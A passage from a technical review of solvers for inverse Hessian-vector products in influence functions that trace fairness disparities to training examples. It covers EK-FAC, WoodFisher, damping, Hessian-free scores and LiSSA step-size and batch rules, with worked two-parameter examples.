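The recursion starts with o₁ = g₁ and k₁ = v, and the final k is the estimate of H⁻¹v. It doesn't require second derivatives or a search for a scaling factor that makes it converge. Sattigeri and colleagues found that far fewer than n steps gave useful results.

One of the proof's two weak points is how it handles the vector oⱼ, which is meant to be Fⱼ⁻¹gⱼ₊₁, the current inverse times the next gradient. After an update, the first recurrence gives the new inverse times the gradient just used, but the next step needs the new inverse times a new gradient. The proof treats these two products as interchangeable by assuming that successive training gradients are close. There is no reason to expect this. Neighbours in a shuffled data set are unrelated examples, and the gradients add up to zero at a minimum, so they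 could all be alike only if they were all near zero.

This is a substantial error. In the first recurrence, the fraction multiplying oⱼ is a number, so each update only rescales o, which always points along g₁, the first training gradient. Every update to k therefore subtracts a multiple of g₁, and the final estimate is v − c·g₁ for some number c. In the two-parameter example, this could take m = (1, 0.2) to the correct answer, (0.1, 2), only if g₁ lay exactly along (−1, 2).

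The number c also tends to be tiny, because it is approximately the dot product of v with the average training gradient, which is close to zero at a minimum of the training loss. The printed recurrences therefore return approximately v, and the fairness scores are close to −m·gᵢ, which doesn't involve the inverse Hessian. If the code follows the printed equations, curvature contributes little to any reduction in disparities the method achieves.

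The starting value is also a weak point. The WoodFisher recursion starts from F₀⁻¹v = v/λ, so starting from k = v sets the initial damping to 1, whereas the paper describes λ as small. Even an exact recursion would then return (F + I)⁻¹v. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, this gives (0.09, 0.18) instead of (0.1, 2), which changes the fairness influence from +0.80 to −0.09 and so reverses its sign. Sattigeri and colleagues later rescale the estimate using validation data, but that multiplies both components by the same number, so it can't correct their ratio.

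To test accuracy, they generated 10,000 points from a version of two moons, a standard toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, that a straight line can separate. They trained networks of depth 1 to 3 with hidden layers of 5 units, then computed each training example's influence on a random test point. Over 10 runs, both IHVP-WoodFisher and a Neumann-series solver, each with 1,000 iterations, matched the exact scores well.

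But these networks have fewer than a hundred parameters, and Sattigeri and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to the mean of the exact ones before measuring their agreement, which hides errors in overall size. They also did not compare against the plain dot product of gradients, so the test can't show whether the recurrences capture any curvature or whether the problem was so easy that curvature hardly mattered.

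### Kronecker-factored curvature

EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian with a matrix whose structure makes it easy to invert. It first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries.

The next step uses the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights on one example is the outer product of two short vectors, the layer's inputs a and the gradient at its outputs u. If the two were independent, the block would split into a Kronecker product of two small matrices:

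Gₗ ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of uuᵀ

For the layer above, A and S have a million entries each, and inverting the block only requires inverting these two matrices. If V is the vector arranged as a matrix in the shape of the layer's weights, the product of the inverse block and the vector is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

The independence assumption can be wrong. For example, if a single weight has a² = 3 and u² = 1 on half of the examples, and the values are reversed on the other half, the average of a²u² is 3, but the product of the averages is 4. EK-FAC corrects for this by keeping the eigenvectors of A and S, which give one direction for each weight in the layer, and measuring the average squared gradient along each direction. To apply the damped inverse, it rotates the vector into these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and rotates back. The fit uses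 gradients computed with labels sampled from the model's predictions, so it estimates the Gauss-Newton Hessian rather than the empirical Fisher matrix.

For a layer with d inputs and e outputs, one product takes about d²e + de² operations, and the extra storage is d² + e² + de numbers. This storage is 3 times the size of the weights when d = e and 5.25 times when one dimension is four times the other, as in many language-model layers (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*).

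Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their derivation assumes that the true matrix and the approximation have the same eigenvectors, so only the eigenvalues can be wrong. But EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so its eigenvectors will generally be wrong too. More computation cannot remove this error, whereas LiSSA, with suitable settings, keeps approaching the right answer as it runs longer.

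Bao and colleagues timed the solvers on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. For each of ten test passages, they scored 500 training passages and compared each method's ranking with the one from conjugate gradients. The rank correlation was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.52 for LiSSA, and 0.22 for a plain dot product of gradients. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA approximate the same vector, so a correlation of 0.52 suggests that at least one of them had not converged.

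EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds per test passage, compared with 15 minutes for conjugate gradients and 75 minutes for LiSSA. But EK-FAC first took 70 minutes to fit, so its total time was shorter than that of conjugate gradients only from the fifth passage on. Studying one or two disparities requires only one or two inverse products, so conjugate gradients would finish first on a model and data set this small. Conjugate gradients requires full passes over the data, which take longer on larger data sets. That may be why Koh and Liang found LiSSA faster than conjugate gradients.

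The approaches can be combined. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds an iterative procedure to EK-FAC and reports stronger results than EK-FAC alone. *Better Hessians Matter* likewise found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores.

### Diagonal and last-layer Hessians

The simplest approximation keeps only the Hessian's diagonal and divides each entry of v by the corresponding diagonal entry. This takes p operations and stores p numbers, but it ignores interactions between parameters. For example, the earlier Hessian with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has curvature 10 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). The diagonal approximation gives 5.05 in both directions, so its inverse is about fifty times too small along (1, −1).

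Another option is to compute the full Hessian for the last layer only and treat everything before it as fixed. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer. With two outputs, that layer has 1,026 parameters and a Hessian of about a million entries, which is easy to invert. The resulting scores miss any effect that a training example has through the earlier layers.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tried both approximations on labelling bias, where annotators mislabel one group more often than another. They took the 4s and 9s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small network and used a diagonal Hessian to compute each training image's influence on the loss, averaged over all misclassified test images. A threshold of 0.5 on these scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped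 labels and only 0.40% of the clean ones. About 1,190 of the 11,800 images had flipped labels, so the method flagged roughly 1,100 images, about 96% of them mislabelled.

This is a good result for such a crude approximation, but the task is easy. A mislabelled digit usually has a high training loss, and the study does not report how many flipped labels a simple ranking by loss would have found. The scores also measure harm to misclassified images, not influence on a group disparity.

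Jørgensen and colleagues used ResNet-18 with a last-layer Hessian on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They flipped the labels of 20% of the images showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from positive to negative. Images with flipped labels again tended to have higher scores, but many images whose labels were unchanged also scored highly. Among the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified X-ray, three had flipped labels, compared with all ten in a similar MNIST example.

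Three wrong labels out of ten is weak evidence. If half of the images were positive before the flips, a tenth of all labels would be wrong, and a random ten would include three or more wrong labels about 7% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer approximation may partly explain the weaker separation. The images, the network and the approximation all changed between the two experiments, so the effect of the approximation can't be isolated from these results.

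### Comparing the solvers

In the table, n is the number of training examples, p the number of parameters, T the number of steps, b the batch size and k the number of stored gradients. A layer has d inputs and e outputs, and the last layer has q parameters. The complexities are approximate and leave out constant factors.

| Solver | Operations for one product | Numbers stored | Main assumptions |
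|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Tnp | p | Positive curvature in every direction |
| LiSSA | Tbp | p | Positive curvature, with suitable scaling and batch size |
| WoodFisher | np² | p² | The empirical Fisher matrix resembles the Hessian |
| M-FAC | kp, after k²p of preparation | kp | As for WoodFisher, with k gradients enough to represent the data |
| IHVP-WoodFisher | Tp | p | As for WoodFisher, with successive gradients nearly equal |
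| EK-FAC | d²e + de² per layer, after fitting | d² + e² + de per layer | Layers don't interact, and the eigenvectors of A and S fit each layer |
| Diagonal Hessian | p, after computing the diagonal | p | Parameters don't interact |
| Last-layer Hessian | q², after an inversion costing q³ | q² | Earlier layers stay fixed |

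## Damping: what it does to the scores and how it is chosen

In practice, most solvers invert H + λI instead of H. The damping, λ, can turn a positive fairness influence into a negative one, though people often treat it as a numerical detail.

### Flat and negative directions

Damping limits the shifts predicted along nearly flat directions. If a gradient's component along an eigenvector is 0.001 and the curvature there is 0.000001, the predicted shift is 1,000. No quadratic approximates a network's loss well over such a distance, and a tiny error in the measured curvature would change the result greatly. Adding damping of 0.01 to the curvature reduces the predicted shift to about 0.1.

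A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian is a different problem, because it means the trained parameters are not at a minimum of the loss. The formula still returns a number, but in that eigenvector's direction it describes how a maximum moves instead of a minimum.

A little damping can make this worse. Dividing by a curvature of −0.05 multiplies a component by −20. With λ = 0.04, the damped curvature is −0.01 and the factor grows to −100. At λ = 0.05, the damped curvature is zero and has no inverse. At λ = 0.051 the factor is +1,000, and it doesn't fall to 20 until λ reaches 0.1. Damping the true Hessian therefore works only if λ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, preferably by a wide margin. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that λ is larger than this size in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. Klochkov and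 Liu warn that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are not necessarily small.

Some papers set the damping to 0.01. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) states that this value ensures the damped Hessian is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. That is true only if every eigenvalue of the undamped Hessian is above −0.01. The paper's theory assumes a strongly convex loss, whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but a deep network's Hessian can have them. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) also uses 0.01, but only on the Hessian of the last layer. If that layer is linear and the loss is cross-entropy, the loss is convex in the layer's parameters, so any positive damping makes the Hessian positive definite.

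The Gauss-Newton Hessian avoids the difficulty for the whole network because, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, adding any positive λ makes it positive definite. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes this combination as the established remedy. The choice of λ then determines how much the flat directions count in the scores.

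### A penalty on distance

Damping has a simple interpretation. Give example i a small extra weight ε, approximate the average loss near the trained parameters by a quadratic, and write Δ for the shift in the parameters. Then add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the shift:

½ΔᵀHΔ + ε g_iᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so HΔ + ε g_i + λΔ = 0, which gives

Δ = −ε (H + λI)⁻¹ g_i

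A damped influence function therefore estimates what would happen if a quadratic penalty kept the parameters near their trained values. In the single solve for a disparity, damping likewise adds (λ/2)‖s‖² to the quadratic that conjugate gradients minimise.

Wei and colleagues use the penalty to keep the shift small enough for the quadratic to be accurate and to stop the solution from growing without bound. The penalty also introduces bias, because ordinary retraining doesn't include it. Ma and Nyarko (2025) write in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* that a large λ makes the computation stable but computes the wrong inverse, while a small λ reduces the bias but can make the solver slow or unstable. Klochkov and Liu check their solver by training the network on a penalised objective of this kind instead of retraining it in the ordinary way.

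Weight decay, a common training penalty on the parameters' distance from zero, also adds a constant to every eigenvalue. Unlike damping, it doesn't bias the scores, because retraining would include the same penalty. It therefore belongs in H.

### How damping can reverse a score

Adding λI leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and adds λ to each eigenvalue. If h_j is the curvature along eigenvector j, and m_j and g_ij are the components of the disparity gradient and the training gradient along it, the damped fairness influence is

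I_i(λ) = −Σ m_j g_ij / (h_j + λ)

A direction with curvature far above λ keeps nearly the same contribution, while one with curvature far below λ loses almost all of it. In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the contributions are −2/(10 + λ) and +0.1/(0.1 + λ):

| Damping λ | Steep direction | Flat direction | Fairness influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | +1.00 | +0.80 |
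| 0.01 | −0.20 | +0.91 | +0.71 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.42 | −0.19 | +0.19 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.18 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| 10 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |

Damping of 0.1 is much smaller than the steep curvature, but it equals the flat curvature, so it halves the flat direction's contribution. At about λ = 0.42 the two contributions cancel, and above that the score is negative. Removing this example from a training set of 1,000 appears to narrow the gap by 0.0008 without damping, but to widen it by 0.00009 with λ = 1. Someone who removes every example with a positive score would drop this one at λ = 0.1 and keep it at λ = 1.

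The reversal requires the two directions to make contributions with opposite signs; otherwise, damping would only shrink the score. A real network has many directions, so some scores will probably reverse, and a score can change sign several times as λ grows.

The undamped score of +0.80 is correct, and damping introduces an error, if the curvature in the flat direction really is 0.1 and the quadratic approximation holds over the whole predicted shift. If the measured 0.1 is mostly noise, the undamped score is mostly noise too.

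### Very large damping and Hessian-free influence

When λ is far above the largest eigenvalue, H + λI is nearly λI, and the fairness influence becomes

I_i ≈ −m·g_i / λ

As λ grows, the influence approaches the dot product of the two gradients, up to sign, divided by λ. In the example, λ times the influence is −1.72 at λ = 100 and −1.88 at λ = 1,000, approaching the −1.9 obtained without the inverse Hessian. Dividing every score by the same λ doesn't change the ranking, so there is little reason to run the solver when λ is this large.

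In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) recommend using the dot product without the inverse Hessian. They argue that a deep network's Hessian is very large, badly conditioned and often has negative eigenvalues, so approximations to its inverse can be numerically unstable, with errors that are hard to quantify. A small λ may not make the Hessian invertible, and a large one brings the result back to the dot product anyway. They say the dot product may miss the exact influence but reliably indicates whether an example helps or harms. In the two-parameter example, however, the dot product gets the sign wrong.

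Their evidence comes mainly from experiments on finding wrong labels. They trained a small network on 200 points from the two-moons problem, 20 of them mislabelled, and found that the dot product separated the mislabelled points clearly, while the usual influence scores mixed them with the rest. They then trained ResNet-34, an image classifier, on five sets of photographs with noisy labels, removed the 5% of images that each method scored as most harmful, and retrained. Average accuracy rose from 80.90% to 82.27% with the dot product, compared with 82.05% for LiSSA and 81.26% for EK-FAC, though LiSSA did better than the dot product on two of the five sets.

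Averaging the dot product over five copies of the network, each with some parameters randomly dropped, raised accuracy to 82.93%. However, on all four data sets where Yang and colleagues varied the dropout rate, rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave identical accuracies and standard deviations to the last printed digit, which suggests that changing the rate had no effect on the computation.

The dot product also saves only a modest share of the total time. On one set of photographs, computing the gradients that every method needs took about 65 seconds. The dot product added 0.03 seconds, LiSSA 7.67 and EK-FAC 22.54, for totals of about 65, 73 and 88 seconds. The advantage would be greater for a larger network, where a solver may fail to converge or run out of memory.

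Yang and colleagues ran two fairness experiments. The first measured influence on the demographic parity difference, using logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, on artificial two-dimensional data. The dot product tracked the usual influence scores closely. This confirms that it can work when curvature matters little, but this setup is very different from a deep network.

In the second, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a sentence answers a question. They ranked the training examples by their combined influence on accuracy and fairness, removed the worst 5%, and fine-tuned again. The dropout version of the dot product improved both accuracy and fairness on all three tasks. LiSSA improved fairness but reduced accuracy on the first task, and improved accuracy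 but reduced fairness on the third.

This is encouraging, but the fairness measure was the share of test sentences whose prediction changed when a program altered the demographic details, not a gap between groups. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still be less accurate on sentences about one group. The first task also had only about 138 test sentences, so one changed prediction moves either measure by 0.7 percentage points.

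### Evidence for keeping the inverse Hessian

Klochkov and Liu compared sentences to test what the inverse Hessian adds. They had the language model Claude 3 Opus write ten factual sentences, on subjects such as the Mona Lisa and the Moon landing, and a paraphrase of each. They computed the gradient of each sentence's loss in OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and measured the similarity of every pair in two ways. The first was cosine similarity, the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. The second put the damped inverse Hessian, with λ = 5, between the two gradients in the dot product and rescaled the result in the same way.

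Unrelated sentences generally looked more alike when compared by their gradients alone than when the inverse Hessian was also used. With the inverse Hessian, a sentence was consistently closer to its own paraphrase than to unrelated text. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the high-curvature directions carry what most sentences share, such as grammar and common words, and that the flatter ones carry specific content. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to the high-curvature directions, much as a search engine gives less weight to words that appear in every document.

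Their own measurements show that this substantially affects only a small fraction of directions. Multiplying the damped inverse by λ gives direction j, with curvature h_j, a weight of λ/(h_j + λ), which is close to 1 when h_j is well below λ. OPT's largest eigenvalue was about 780, so at λ = 5 the steepest direction had a weight of 0.006. The average eigenvalue was 0.0000093, so the eigenvalues sum to about 12,000. At most about 2,400 of the 1.3 billion directions can therefore have curvature above 5 and a weight below one half. The damped score is a plain dot product with reduced weight on a few thousand directions, which was apparently enough to separate paraphrases from unrelated text.

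The test used only one model, one value of λ and 20 sentences. The reported scaling factor of 0.003 should make LiSSA diverge along a direction with curvature 780, so either the scaling factor or the eigenvalue estimate is probably wrong. The test also measures how well the method recognises paraphrases, which is different from predicting the effect of removing an example.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared EK-FAC with the plain dot product more directly in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They retrained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, on many random subsets of a collection of small photographs. For each subset, they added up the influence scores of its examples. They then measured the correlation between these totals and the retrained models' losses, which is called the linear datamodeling score. EK-FAC consistently scored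 higher than the plain dot product.

Wei and colleagues got more mixed results when they continued training a finished model with and without an example. Plain gradients sometimes predicted the difference well at first but became less accurate as training went on. Influence functions with curvature lost less accuracy over time but never matched the best results from plain gradients. The gradient dot product may be good enough for a small edit to an existing model, but the evidence favours including curvature when retraining from scratch, which moves the parameters much further.

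### Damping as an average over nearby models

Kreer and colleagues also offer a different way to think about damping. In place of a single trained model, they consider a cloud of models around it, in which parameters w have a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ ℓ(z_k, w) − (γ/2)‖w − θ‖²)

A probability distribution over models favors those that fit the training data well and lie close to the trained parameters θ, and γ sets how tightly it concentrates around θ. The local Bayesian influence of an example is the rate at which the average of a quantity over this distribution changes as the example gains weight. By a standard result in statistical physics, this rate equals minus the covariance, under the distribution, between the example's loss and that quantity. If the quantity is a disparity, and models that fit example i badly tend to have a smaller disparity, then the covariance is negative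 and the influence is positive, so more weight on the example increases the average disparity.

The link to damping comes from approximating the cloud by a normal distribution. Because the exponent sums the losses instead of averaging them, the distribution's covariance matrix is (nH + γI)⁻¹. Replacing the example's loss and the disparity by their linear approximations gives

−mᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹g_i = −(1/n) mᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g_i, where λ = γ/n

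The leading term of the Bayesian influence is the damped fairness influence divided by n. The next term involves the curvature of the disparity and of the example's loss, which an ordinary influence function ignores. Kreer and colleagues caution that the normal approximation is not valid for deep networks, so the Bayesian influence may differ considerably from its leading term.

With 1,000 training examples and no damping, the cloud in the two-parameter example has a standard deviation of 0.01 along the steep direction and 0.1 along the flat one. Damping of 1 cuts the standard deviation along the flat direction to 0.03 and barely changes the other. The flat direction then contributes less to the scores because the models in the cloud differ less along it.

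The conversion between γ and λ also matters when reading papers. With 50,000 examples, a λ of 0.01 on the average loss is the same as 500 on the summed loss. Wei and colleagues also sum the loss, so their λ values can't be compared directly with those for an average loss.

To estimate the covariance without inverting a matrix, Kreer and colleagues take noisy training steps near the trained model and record the losses at each step. In the retraining tests on ResNet-9, their method matched EK-FAC, though EK-FAC was about five times faster. On a small language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC. On the largest language models they timed, it was about a hundred times faster, but that test scored only 400 training passages. Each step requires a forward pass over every example being scored, so 2,000 steps and 50,000 training examples would take 100 million forward passes.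 For a single disparity, a solver such as LiSSA will usually need less computation.

The method still requires a choice of damping. It replaces λ with γ, and Kreer and colleagues say that they lack a rigorous understanding of how to set γ.

### Choosing the value

Published damping values vary widely. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists defaults of 0.00001 for direct inversion, 0.001 for LiSSA and 0.01 for conjugate gradients, while Klochkov and Liu used 5. Some of the variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in goals.

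A small fixed λ is chosen to make the curvature matrix invertible and the solver stable, not to make the scores accurate. Its effect also depends on the scale of the loss, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every curvature by ten, so the same λ becomes a tenth as large relative to the curvature.

Setting λ to a multiple of the average eigenvalue fixes the problem of units. One can estimate the average from Hessian-vector products with random vectors, without computing any individual eigenvalue. The damping then scales with typical curvature, but typical curvature is hard to define in a network with a few very steep directions. In the two-parameter example, the average is 5.05, and setting λ to a tenth of that is enough to make the influence slightly negative, at −0.03.

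Damping can also be set as a multiple of the largest eigenvalue. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, multiplied the largest absolute eigenvalue of a small linear network by factors from 0.001 to 10. Any factor above 1 guarantees positive curvature in every direction, even with the true Hessian. For OPT, however, a tenth of the largest eigenvalue would be 78, which would bring the scores close to the plain dot product in nearly every direction. A tenth of the average eigenvalue would be less than 0.000001, which would leave the flat directions almost undamped. An iterative solver also needs more steps when λ is smaller.

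Wang, Deng and colleagues tested whether the eigenvalue spectrum could guide the choice of λ. They set λ to the eigenvalue 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the ranked list and measured the linear datamodeling score. None of these points worked consistently across their six combinations of data and model.

Choosing the λ whose scores best agree with retraining aims directly at accuracy. In one of their experiments, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the agreement score for conjugate gradients. The best value differed between data sets and models, but the agreement score typically rose to a single peak and then fell. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the correlation increases as λ rises from zero, so some damping is better than none. Comparisons between the dot product and influence functions are therefore doubtful when λ is poorly chosen, because bad damping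 alone can make curvature look useless.

The obvious drawback is that the network must be retrained many times. Wang, Deng and colleagues used 50 retrained models for each experiment. The same models can test every candidate λ, and measuring the disparity on them is as easy as measuring a loss, so the method is practical for a network that trains in an hour but not for one that takes a month.

To avoid retraining, they derived a rule from the empirical Fisher matrix F. With m as the gradient of the quantity of interest, the rule computes

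t_k = mᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏ F m, for k = 1, 2 and 3

and chooses the λ at which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over a set of test examples, is closest to 0.5. The ratio approaches 1 when λ swamps all the curvature, so a value of 0.5 marks a point partway towards the plain dot product. In their tests the rule gave much better scores than no damping, often close to the best available.

It is less clear that the rule suits a group disparity. Wang, Deng and colleagues assume that the test example resembles the training data, but a disparity gradient is the difference between two groups' gradients, so whatever the groups share cancels out. In the two-parameter example, with H in place of F, the rule picks λ ≈ 0.35 and gives an influence of +0.03. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well as 0.5. Here those thresholds would give +0.09 and −0.01, so the sign depends on a choice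 that hardly affects their measure of success. Scores near zero add little to the total for a large subset, but their signs matter to anyone who removes every example with a positive score.

A method can also agree with retraining much better over large subsets than for single examples. On a small network for handwritten digits, Ma and Nyarko's method reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.49 but a correlation of only 0.022 with leave-one-out retraining. They describe both figures as comparable to those of the best existing methods.

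The remaining option is to choose λ by the disparity after correction. For each candidate, one computes the scores, edits or retrains the model, and measures disparity and accuracy on validation data. Sattigeri and colleagues already tune the size of their edit on validation data, and λ could be added to that search, with the plain dot product as one candidate. Each candidate requires a new solve, plus a training run if the correction involves retraining.

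Choosing the λ that gives the lowest disparity optimises the result people want, but the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to understate the true disparity, so the final figure has to come from separate test data. The chosen λ may also give wrong scores for individual examples, so this would be a reasonable way to choose a correction but a poor basis for telling someone that a particular record caused the gap.

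## Scaling factor, batch size and number of steps

Besides the damping λ, LiSSA requires a scaling factor η, a batch size and a number of steps. Bad choices can make the solver diverge or return a plausible vector that gives some training examples a fairness influence with the wrong sign.

### The scaling factor as a step size

LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent with step size η on the quadratic ½uᵀ(H + λI)u − vᵀu, where v is the disparity gradient. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues) shows the same equivalence for batches of one example. The code tracks r = u/η, so it multiplies by η at the end to recover u.

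Some versions don't need the final multiplication by the step size η. *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* (Eaton, 2024) scales both v and the Hessian by η, so the update starts from ηv and converges directly to the inverse Hessian-vector product. Multiplying by η again would make every score too small.

Eaton also derives the update by differentiating ordinary training, computing each parameter's derivative alongside the parameter at every step. The derivative then has the same stability limit as training, so if plain gradient descent was stable near the end of training, its learning rate is a sensible first guess for η. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each parameter's step, so its learning rate does not carry over in this way.

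### How large the scaling factor can be

With the full Hessian, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h by 1 − η(h + λ). The error converges to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/(h_max + λ), where h_max is the largest eigenvalue.

In the two-parameter example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and no damping, η = 0.19 multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.9 at each step, so the error alternates in sign and shrinks. At η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the error is nearly 14,000 times its original size. Setting η to 1/(h_max + λ) removes the error in the steepest direction in one step and never makes errors alternate in sign.

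If h + λ is negative, no positive η makes the iteration converge, because the factor is always above 1. The divergence can be slow enough to miss. With a curvature of −0.05, damping of 0.01 and η = 0.1, the error grows by 4% in ten steps and by a factor of 54 in a thousand.

### Why small batches can diverge

Klochkov and Liu prove one result about the average of many runs and another about a single run. For the average, they require η < 1/(h_max + λ) and show that

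‖E u_t − u*‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖u₀ − u*‖

Here u* is the exact inverse Hessian-vector product and E is the average over random batches. The batch size does not appear in the formula because the batch Hessians average to the full Hessian.

For a single run, with H̃ for the Hessian on one batch, there must also be some δ between 0 and 1 such that

(I − η(H + λI))² + η²(E H̃² − H²) ≼ (1 − δ)I

The symbol ≼ means that the inequality holds in every direction. The first term on the left is the shrinkage that the full Hessian would produce, and the second is the extra error from the spread of the batch Hessians around it. Under this condition,

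E‖u_t − u*‖² ≤ (1 − δ)ᵗ (2‖u₀ − u*‖² + ‖u*‖²) + η²Δ/δ

where Δ is the average squared length of (H − H̃)u*. More steps shrink the first term but leave the second, which comes from sampling.

An example with one parameter shows how the average can converge while single runs do not. Suppose one training example in ten has a curvature of 100 and the rest have zero curvature, so the average is 10, and take η = 0.1 with no damping. With a batch size of one, each step leaves the error unchanged with probability 0.9 and multiplies it by −9 with probability 0.1. The average factor is zero, so the average over infinitely many runs is correct after one step. But the average squared error grows ninefold at every step. Klochkov and Liu construct a classification task with the same behaviour.

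With a batch of B examples, each step multiplies the squared error by 9/B instead, so a batch of 10 shrinks it by 10% per step. Keeping a batch of one and cutting η to 0.01 shrinks it by the same amount with a tenth of the data. Koh and Liang's single-example batches can therefore work, provided η is small enough for the example with the highest curvature and not just for the average curvature.

### A rule for all three settings

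The single-run condition is hard to check directly, so Klochkov and Liu replace it with a simpler assumption about the Gauss-Newton Hessian:

E H̃² − H² ≼ (C/B) Tr(H) H

Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues, and C is a constant that they take to be 2. The settings that follow are

- η = 1/(h_max + λ)
- B ≥ C · Tr(H)/h_max
- a number of steps T of order 1/(ηλ)

The rule for batch size comes from comparing the steepest and flattest directions. With this η, a step removes all the average error in the steepest direction and leaves only noise, which multiplies the squared error by at most η²C Tr(H) h_max/B. In a direction with no curvature, damping alone multiplies the squared error by (1 − ηλ)² = (ηh_max)². The noise factor is no larger than this if B is at least C · Tr(H)/h_max. For example, if k directions were equally steep and the rest flat, the batch would need at least Ck examples.

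C = 2 may be too low. In Klochkov and Liu's derivation, C is roughly the average of r⁴, where r² is an example's squared gradient length divided by the mean. If a tenth of the examples had gradients of equal length and the rest had zero gradient, r² would be 10 for that tenth and C would be 10, which requires a batch five times as large as C = 2 does. A well-trained classifier can come close to this, because its confident predictions contribute little curvature. Klochkov and Liu found that the noise fell in inverse proportion to batch size in three networks, but they compared only the traces of the two sides, which doesn't test the relation in every direction.

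Group disparities are another reason to use larger batches. A group that makes up 1% of the training set is missing from 37% of random batches of 100, so any curvature that comes mainly from that group enters the calculation only at some steps.

### Measuring the curvature

Neither statistic requires the full Hessian. To estimate the trace, one draws a random vector g with p independent normal entries of variance 1/p and computes gᵀHg. Its average is Tr(H)/p, the mean eigenvalue. In the two-parameter example, gᵀHg is 10g₁² + 0.1g₂², and each squared entry averages one half, so the average is 5.05. Klochkov and Liu used 1,600 such vectors for each network.

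To estimate the largest eigenvalue of H, Klochkov and Liu multiply H on both sides by a random matrix Φ with d rows, which takes d Hessian-vector products. The result, ΦHΦᵀ, is only d by d, so standard software can find its largest eigenvalue. Subtracting Tr(H)/d corrects for the average inflation that the random matrix causes. They suggest d = 5,000. Storing Φ would take as much memory as 5,000 copies of the network, so they regenerate its entries from a random seed when needed.

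A simpler alternative is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H and rescales the result. The vector turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the factor by which H stretches it approaches h_max.

Klochkov and Liu applied their rule to two image classifiers, using the ImageNet photographs, and three language models, using web text. The table gives their results for λ = 5:

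| Network | Parameters | Mean eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | η, at most | Batch, at least | Steps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 0.00132 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.000817 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.00000928 | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 0.00000569 | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.0000818 | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

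For ResNet-18, the trace is 11 million × 0.00132, or about 14,500. The rule gives η = 1/275 = 0.0036 and a batch size of 2 × 14,500/270, or about 108. Klochkov and Liu set T = 2/(ηλ), which is 133 steps with η rounded down to 0.003. These values agree with the table after rounding. But for ResNet-50, the same formula gives a batch size of about 87, so the table's value of 5 is probably a mistake.

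Batch sizes for language models are measured in tokens, the word fragments that the models predict, so a single passage usually contains enough tokens for a batch. This assumes that the gradients for different tokens in a passage are mostly uncorrelated.

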